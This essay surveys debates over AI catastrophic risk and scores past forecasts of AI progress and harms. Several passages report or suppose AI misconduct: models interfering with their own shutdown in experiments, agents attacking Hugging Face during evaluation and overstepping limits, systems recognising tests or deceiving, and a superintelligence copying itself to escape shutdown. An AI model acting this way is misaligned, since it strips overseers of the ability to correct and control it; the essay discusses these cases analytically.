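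Some sceptics distinguish between invention, innovation and adoption, which people often confuse. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products that businesses and consumers can use. Adoption happens when people and organisations change how they work to use them. A breakthrough in invention can happen overnight, but innovation and adoption each have their own limits on how fast they can happen.

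Electricity shows how slow adoption can be. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little to raise productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people.

Innovation can be slow too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but their development took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing millions of times.

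Figures on the spread of AI can overstate how quickly people are putting it to use. About 40% of US adults adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But a computer was a large purchase, and opening a chatbot is free. Narayanan and Kapoor note in a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

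Some sceptics reject predictions of catastrophe because they distinguish AI's capabilities from its power, which they define as the ability to change its environment. They accept that AI's capabilities may grow indefinitely, but think people can stop it from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Engineers already know many ways to do this that don't require the system to share human values. They can give a system access only to what its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible and install cut-offs that stop it automatically when something goes wrong.

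Sceptics also expect organisations to test AI on minor work before trusting it with anything important. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it steals them. Its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. An asteroid posed this kind of risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. No measurement could settle the chance of a nuclear war this way. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't make a speculative risk small, and 2% was a sensible figure to plan with until the astronomers had their measurements.

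A 2026 LessWrong post criticising the sceptics' view, *ai is not normal technology*, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that slow early adoption doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives society many chances to step in. A stronger objection to this is that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them, before any hospital, bank or regulator had a decision to make about them. AI companies probably face the fewest obstacles to adopting new models, because their staff are keen to use them and know how to. Narayanan (2026) acknowledged part of this in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, telling AI researchers that the question of how to adapt to AI had reached their own field first.

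Trials on minor work are also less reassuring if a system can recognise that it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can use AI to detect it and can look inside the system. But looking inside is of limited help while researchers understand, as Amodei put it, only a tiny fraction of what happens there. Their essay also leaves out military AI, where commanders may have less time for cautious trials.

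The two authors have softened their position on recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they wrote that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to it, but added in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. In the July keynote, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. He went further in a September post, writing that "full" self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, could upset the balance that keeps humans in control. He thinks governments should regulate that process directly rather than limit computing power.

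Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, now say they take self-improvement seriously and expect capabilities to keep growing quickly. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects, and they see a widening gap between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones. When they asked leading AI agents to conduct open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

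These sceptics' optimism now depends on AI not improving itself fully autonomously, but AI companies are working hard towards that kind of self-improvement. OpenAI says that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely, yet the company's goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 would bring it much closer.

### Would an intelligent machine want to dominate?

LeCun thinks people wrongly assume that intelligence and ambition go together. Even among humans, he says, the most intelligent are seldom the ones who most want to rule. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the human drive for dominance evolved because our ancestors lived in groups where status helped them survive and have children. AI has no such history, so they think it would want power only if somebody built that desire into it.

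LeCun also thinks engineers can design AI to be safe. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that uses a model of the world to predict the results of its possible actions, then picks the plan that best meets its objectives. Some objectives would be fixed limits that the system could not learn to ignore. He compares this to making jet engines reliable, which engineers did by improving real engines, not by proving in advance that flight was safe.

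Stuart Russell replied to LeCun with an example of instrumental convergence in a 2019 online debate. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, and a person who might switch it off on the way. If there is a 1% chance of that, the robot succeeds 99% of the time when it leaves the person alone and every time when it disables the person first. The robot scores better by disabling the person, however small the chance of being switched off.

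LeCun answered that a competent designer would add a safeguard. If the robot gains one point for getting the coffee and loses ten for disabling someone, it will leave people alone. This solves the problem as Russell stated it, but the penalty covers only what the designer thought of. A robot that loses points for disabling people might lock the door behind it. LeCun expects engineers to find and close such gaps, as they do with other machines, while Russell fears that a very capable system will exploit one before anyone can close it.

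The shutdown experiments partly support both Russell and LeCun. Models with no evolutionary history did interfere with their own shutdown, as Russell's argument would suggest. But some of them stopped interfering when researchers gave clearer instructions, the kind of fix LeCun expects. The agents that companies sell today mostly don't follow LeCun's design, so even if he is right that safe AI is possible, he could be wrong about what people will build.

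A related argument is that humanity will have many chances to stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer is simple: "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn off the computers if AI tried to wipe them out. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in a 2023 essay that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips, so it would have reason to keep them alive until machines ran the entire economy, which is still a long way off.

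Some sceptics argue that people will have chances to intervene before AI causes a catastrophe. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the checkpoints argument. They find it weakest for checkpoints that come after someone has built a superintelligence. Such a system could foresee a shutdown attempt and store copies of itself elsewhere. It could also become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would do great damage. They think people have a better chance of stopping before a superintelligence is built, but only if people recognise the danger in time and agree on what to do. No leading lab joined the six-month pause that campaigners called for in 2023.

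In most imagined contests, a superintelligence beats people partly because it is defined as far better than they are at skills such as hacking and persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system is possible. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, because speed and computing power help less in persuasion than in chess. If they are right, a system that needed human helpers would find it harder to recruit them.

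The argument that people would stop before a catastrophe looks a little stronger now than when Swoboda and colleagues wrote about it. The four biggest labs have endorsed a slower pace, so at least some of the people in charge recognise a danger, but the labs have no binding agreement to slow down.

### Can self-improvement run away?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. A better designer makes faster progress only if the next improvement isn't much harder to find than the last, and improvements usually get harder to find. Economists have estimated that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

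Thorstad adds that enormous growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess programs. He also expects bottlenecks similar to the slow experiments that hold back medical research.

A small difference in how quickly improvements get harder leads to very different futures. Suppose AI takes 12 months (an invented figure) to double its abilities for the first time.

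| How long each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 30% less than the one before | A little over 3 years |
| The same as the one before | 10 years |
| 20% more than the one before | About 26 years |

AI helps to build better AI in all three cases, but only the top row describes an explosion. To show that an explosion will happen, researchers would therefore need evidence that each round of improvement makes the next one quicker, as well as evidence that AI is speeding up research.

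The best recent evidence doesn't settle that. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help, with substantial uncertainty. That is a large effect, but one measured speed-up can't distinguish between the rows of the table. Outsiders also can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic, which commissioned the report, had the most useful evidence redacted.

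In the September post, Narayanan lists the steps from handing AI a task to an intelligence explosion. AI would have to do the task alone, then automate the whole process, speed up progress, and finally improve itself. Software companies have already tested the early steps. At many of them, AI now writes nearly all the code, yet they still employ engineers and release new features only moderately faster. He expects something similar in AI research, with people doing the work that falls between tasks and is hard to specify. He also worries that researchers who all consult the same few models will end up with similar ideas.

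Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI start-up Mechanize, emphasises the shortage of chips for experiments. If a company had a million automated researchers but no more chips than before, most of them would have to wait to run their experiments. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he argued against expecting an explosion in AI capabilities driven by software alone. He expects AI to change the world mainly by automating work across the whole economy, which takes much longer than writing better programs.

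In a debate in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. These forecasts make him a sceptic only by the standards of the AI industry. A government that saw the same chance of such an upheaval within about two years would have to start preparing at once.

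The objection about diminishing returns also has a good answer, because they slow progress only if research effort grows more slowly than the problems get harder. Chips kept improving exponentially for decades, even though successive improvements took more and more research. Training 18 times as many chip researchers took decades, but a company can run 18 times as many copies of an AI system as soon as it has the computers.

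More importantly, people could lose control without an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith's argument holds even if AI improves gradually, and the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require a sudden leap. Williams similarly argues that the sceptical case as a whole shows, at most, that believers in imminent superintelligence are wrong about speed and scale, and that they could still be right about where AI is heading. Slower progress would, however, give people more time to find and correct mistakes.

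### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Bender and Gebru object both to the prediction of extinction and to how people talk about it. After the open letter of March 2023 called for a pause on training, they and two colleagues published a statement saying that the letter ignored the harm companies were already doing. Their examples included exploited workers, data taken without permission, large amounts of synthetic text and images, and power concentrated in a few hands. On this view, legislators who spend time on a hypothetical superintelligence have less time for these problems.

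A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) similarly criticises the idea that only the people building superintelligence can protect humanity from it.

Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into four supposed effects of extinction talk: it attracts hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each, they ask whether it has happened, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it takes attention away from present harms.

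Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. They accept that there may be some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for example, helps with present harms but might do nothing to prevent a takeover.

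Some sceptics argue that predictions of catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then reported how worried they were about different risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which were their greater concern throughout.

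This is good evidence that alarming headlines don't displace readers' other worries. It is much weaker evidence about parliaments and research funders, whose time and money are limited. Years of coverage may also have a different effect from a few headlines. Swoboda and colleagues cite figures suggesting that public interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown, as has funding for organisations that work on it, but both might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

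Some sceptics accept that AI could be very dangerous but attribute the danger to human carelessness, malice and gullibility. They argue that society has good reasons to reduce these failings anyway, so it needn't devote much effort to studying machine takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may need to study takeovers to learn which failings matter most. They add that if every possible disaster counts as a human failing, the advice to reduce human failings is true but useless.

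Dismissing AI can also be a distraction. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) complains that much of the political left has chosen to hate, mock and ignore a technology that could affect billions of livelihoods. People who are sure that AI barely works have little reason to plan for mass unemployment.

The charge is most persuasive as a claim about priorities. Narayanan and Kapoor rank inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press above takeover by AI because they think these harms are much more likely. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million could reasonably agree with them, but someone who puts it at 10% could not. Experiments on newspaper readers cannot establish which estimate is right.

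### Would delay cost more lives than it saves?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Earlier that year, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that AI can't want to kill anyone because it is only mathematics and code, which people own and control. The July attack shows the weakness of this second argument, because the software did something nobody had asked for even though it had no wants.

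His point about delay gets stronger as AI improves, because more capable AI could save more people. It also corrects the common mistake of assuming that waiting does no harm.

However, a small reduction in extinction risk could offset the deaths caused by delay. On the LEAP panel's median forecasts, rapid AI progress would prevent 1.15 million deaths from three major infectious diseases in 2050. If a year's delay meant one more year at the higher death rate, the extra deaths would equal about 0.014% of the people alive today. The delay would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.014 percentage points, or about 1 in 7,000. Even if AI's total benefits were ten times larger, a reduction of 0.14 points would offset the loss from delay.

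Two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about when to build it, because their own chances of dying soon differ. An American aged 80 has about a 5% chance of dying within a year, while a healthy 30-year-old's chance is below 0.2%. If advanced AI would cure whatever was about to kill them, a purely selfish 80-year-old should accept a year's delay only if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about five percentage points. An equally selfish 30-year-old should accept the delay for a small fraction of one point.

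The case for caution is much stronger if future generations count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that from a utilitarian standpoint, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Humanity could still have a very long future after a delay, but not after extinction. The calculations for people alive today don't depend on that kind of utilitarianism, which many people reject.

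Andreessen's case is strongest where delay would not make AI safer, for example if careful companies stopped and careless ones carried on. Restrictions could even increase the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if developers make models useless for finding software flaws, the people who protect hospitals and power stations will lose a valuable tool, while determined attackers train their own models.

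A delay could also be limited to some kinds of AI. A government could slow the development of general-purpose agents without restricting specialised programs, such as one that predicts the shapes of proteins. Patients would lose less than if all AI were delayed, but they would still lose whatever the more general systems might have discovered.

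## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Company leaders have more often overestimated its progress, and several of the dates they gave have passed without the promised result.

A claim can be scored only if it named a result and a date, and many well-known claims about AI named neither. A forecast that gave an event a 10% chance isn't wrong just because the event happened, since one in ten of the events that a good forecaster rates at 10% should happen. Repeated unlikely outcomes that differ from the forecasts in the same direction are better evidence of error.

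### What forecasters expected in 2022

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) included 172 questions, 38 of which had answers by mid-2025. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
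|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these four results were independent, the chance of all four occurring would be about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'. But the results share a cause, which is that language models improved faster than either group expected, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

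The experts predicted AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did, but that doesn't make them better forecasters in general. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The median expert predicted that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Experts in both fields predicted more change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

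Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

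The institute had hoped that the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts would show whose views about extinction to trust, but it found almost no correlation between that accuracy and how worried people were about extinction. So neither side of the argument about catastrophe can cite this tournament as proof of its better judgment.

### One-year forecasts did much better

At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the 421 responses together with the survey's organisers. This table gives the benchmark results.

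| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

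The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The median forecast for Cybench, a hacking test, was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on it because such scores would attract scrutiny.

These forecasters had an easier task than the XPT's participants. They were predicting one year ahead instead of nearly three, and OpenAI's o3 model had just raised some of the starting scores, such as FrontierMath's from 2% to 24%. The organisers updated the reference figures to reflect this a few weeks after opening the survey. The forecasters also expected unusually fast progress, and half of them thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

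Even so, they badly underestimated AI revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Tripling the correct figure, as the bolder forecasters might have done, would still have given only $19.2 billion.

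People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later. This may be because the two groups disagree less about benchmark scores than about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, who expects a much longer wait. They disagree considerably about whether rising benchmark scores are a sign that AI is getting close to doing everything people can do.

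### The LEAP panel was too slow

Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) underestimated AI progress, even though the panel began in 2025, when they had already seen three years of rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

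Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP panelist, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it passed that score a year early. One of his mistakes was to assume that scores rise by a fixed number of points. On many tests, a score can double from 10% to 20% about as easily as it doubled from 2% to 4%, so a test that looks nearly impossible one year can soon be half solved.

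The panel made a similar error about programming. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score in 2026 would be 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult coding problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost as soon as the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The miss is less dramatic than it sounds because the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

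A clearer case comes from spring 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. METR tracks this length, measured in the hours a human expert would need. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR announced a figure of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance for 2028. If the length of tasks AI can manage doubles every four to seven months, as it has for some software tasks, it would pass eight hours between late 2026 and early 2027.

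### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous math problems. Only one had been solved when LEAP asked experts whether AI would solve another or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

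In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, followed on 20 November. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). By the next day, independent mathematicians had used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

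LEAP's 20% looks very low now, but it may partly reflect the question's resolution rules. A solution counts only once the Clay institute accepts it, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of the waiting period. His forecast will probably score very well, even though AI solved two of the problems before 2027 began. For the one earlier solution, the Clay institute's announcement came seven years after publication. A delay that long would make the official answer for 2030 "no" as well.

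However, paperwork can't explain the AI researchers' forecast of 2054. The best public prediction came from an executive. At the start of 2025, Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. His date was a few months too early, and a different company solved one. Mayland weighted that remark heavily and put the chance of a solution by 2030 at 40%, twice the panel's median.

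### The score for *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might automate programming, then AI research, and lead to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his coauthors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but each thought a later date more likely than not. Readers often mistook the title for a firm prediction.

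The authors have graded themselves by comparing real progress with the scenario's pace. A grade of 75%, for example, means that a year of the scenario's events takes 16 months in reality.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. By August the range was 70% to 90%, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The estimate depends on how the predictions are averaged. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

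The authors graded their own forecasts, which gave them some freedom in choosing what to count, but they also list their failures. They expected the public to be much more concerned about AI than polls suggest, and China to bring its AI projects together under central control by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. They also underestimated revenue. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

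The scenario's record so far is very good for such an extreme forecast. But the events that made it famous were due in 2027, and it could be wrong about the intelligence explosion even if it is right about the developments leading up to it.

### Executives and sceptics by the same rule

The table judges dated claims by what each person said at the time, including any "may" or "probably".

| Who and when | Claim | Result by December 2026 |
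|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | "Increasingly likely" that AI will surpass any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AGI "will probably get developed" by January 2029 | Open |
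| Sam Altman, June 2025 | Systems that work out new insights will probably arrive in 2026 | Correct |
| Sam Altman, October 2025 | A goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Open |
| Yann LeCun, 2022 | A model trained only on text will never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Missed |
| Yann LeCun, March 2025 | No "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within two years | Open until March 2027 |
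| Gary Marcus, January 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | Correct |
| Gary Marcus, on a July 2025 forecast of AI's progress in maths | "Pure fantasy" | Missed |

Amodei didn't say whose code his prediction covered. One LEAP panelist thought he meant all the code in the United States and called the prediction "a fantastic dud". By September 2026, AI was writing nearly all the code at many software companies, so on a narrower reading his prediction came true about a year late.

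His larger claim is harder to judge. An AI system that helps prove the Riemann hypothesis has passed the level of a Nobel laureate in one field, but "almost all things" is a much higher standard, and leading AI agents were still failing at open-ended research in November. His 2024 statement that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 can't really be wrong, because "could" allows for any later date.

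In December 2024, Musk's deadline was a year away. In January 2026, he moved it to the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest, so it was again one to two years away. He also put the chance that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%, but a year later he said 2030 or 2031, which is inconsistent with having been certain of 2030.

Altman was right that AI would produce new insights, and the proofs of 2026 are a clear example. He also set OpenAI the goal of building an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. AI was speeding up research at leading labs by then, but interns vary so much that almost any capable system could be judged to have met or missed the goal. His date for a fully automated researcher is a target, and companies often set targets that they expect to miss.

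AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also marks Amodei's claim about code and Musk's about 2025 as missed. The source is a small, unsigned website. One of the five forecasts it had settled came true, but that rate means little because the sample is so small and the site picks the most attention-grabbing forecasts it can find.

Todd judges the company leaders less harshly, finding them only a little too optimistic. He suggests reading "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". Amodei's claim about code fits that rule. Musk's claim about 2025 will too if the present deadline holds, but that is very uncertain. The rule is also based on a period of unusually fast progress, and the same statements would now look far too optimistic if progress had stalled in 2025.

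LeCun's 2022 claim proved wrong within little more than a year, as language models learned to answer questions about everyday physics from text alone. His 2025 forecast directly contradicts Amodei's, and it will soon be clear which of them is wrong, unless they disagree about what counts as a genius. LeCun had a stronger case when he argued that training ever larger models on ever more text would not be enough. Todd attributes recent progress to that kind of training combined with learning by trial and error, longer reasoning, and software that lets models act as agents.

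**Marcus**, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, was right that AGI would not arrive in 2025, and had offered to bet Musk $1 million on it. He was also largely right that AI agents would be heavily hyped that year but remain unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found in February that agents still failed on longer tasks. Marcus's worst miss was dismissing a forecast about mathematics by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who was one of the few people to foresee how far AI would get in the field.

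Predicting that AGI won't arrive this year is safe, like the XPT's "no change" rule, because the prediction will be right every year until AGI arrives. Marcus deserves credit for correcting Musk, but his forecast was much easier than Schmidt's.

### Where timelines stand now

The median expert on the LEAP panel gives an 80% chance that AGI, on the panel's demanding definition, will arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's midpoint is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster's midpoint is 2047. Someone who held both of the median expert's views would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%.

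The panel answered in April and May 2026, before AI progress sped up that summer and before AI solved either Millennium problem. It underestimated progress on FrontierMath, coding and task length, so its forecast of 2050 is probably too late, though it is unclear by how much. A four-year error on a test doesn't imply a four-year error on every office job, and the definition requires AI to beat strong professionals in all of them at a reasonable price.

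The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is at the other extreme, and its dates have moved a lot this year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it.

By August the group was also forecasting when AI would become a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would do better with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

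In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all said it would probably arrive in 2027. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. From this, they calculated that AI's contribution had sped up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast. They then tried several ways of extending the trend, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028.

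That is a serious warning from people with a good record, but it rests on narrow evidence. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and at the low end of that range progress would be much closer to what the group had expected in August. Several of the methods also draw on the same information from Anthropic, including its staff's own impressions of how much AI helps them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The forecast changed a lot in three months and could change back. The authors say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

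Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation lies between the panel's date and the project's. Different definitions explain only part of the gap between the two groups. AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would meet LEAP's definition of AGI, apart from its conditions on price and public sale. Lifland and his co-authors think there is a roughly even chance of such AI by the end of 2027, while the median LEAP expert's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

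## Which predicted harms and benefits have come about?

AI has delivered some of its predicted benefits in mathematics, but much less in medicine and the wider economy. Predictions of mass misuse and vanishing jobs have come true late, only partly, or not at all. Predictions that AI agents would overstep the limits people set for them came true in July 2026, though without serious damage.

Predictions about AI's effects are harder to score than predictions about its abilities. Anyone can check whether a program solved a maths problem by a given date, but effects may take years to appear and tend to have several causes. If young programmers can't find work, high interest rates may be as much to blame as AI. A warning can also lead people to prevent the harm. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived. Little went wrong, but that doesn't show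 the warning was false, because governments and companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs.

| Who and when | Prediction | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI will outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, so hospitals should stop training them | Wrong about the need for radiologists |
| OpenAI, 2019 | People could use GPT-2 to produce deceptive and abusive text on a large scale | Wrong about GPT-2, partly right about later models |
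| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Half of entry-level office jobs could disappear in one to five years | Open until May 2030; the effect so far is much smaller |
| AI safety researchers, 2008 and 2016 | AI systems will cheat and seek resources in ways nobody intended | Correct |
| Dario Amodei, 2024 | AI could fit 50 to 100 years of medical progress into 5 to 10 | Too early to judge |

### GPT-2 and fake text

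In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), warned that people could use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of its seven authors. They called withholding the full model an experiment and said they weren't sure it was right.

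OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a version 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review. In a follow-up report, OpenAI said it had found no malicious uses of the released versions, although outside researchers had found that the model's output could be as credible as *New York Times* articles. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and still saw no strong evidence of misuse.

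A simpler explanation for this result than caution is that GPT-2 wasn't much use to criminals. It often took several attempts to produce a good passage, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. Caution probably doesn't explain the result because five other groups had already replicated the full model, as *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports, though some also released theirs in stages.

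The misuse OpenAI warned about in 2019 did occur with later models, about five years after the warning. In May 2024 the company said it had stopped five covert influence campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that used its models. It also said that its models didn't seem to have won any of them a much larger audience.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

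Ten years later, hospitals still need radiologists. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton's remark. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been talking only about analysing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

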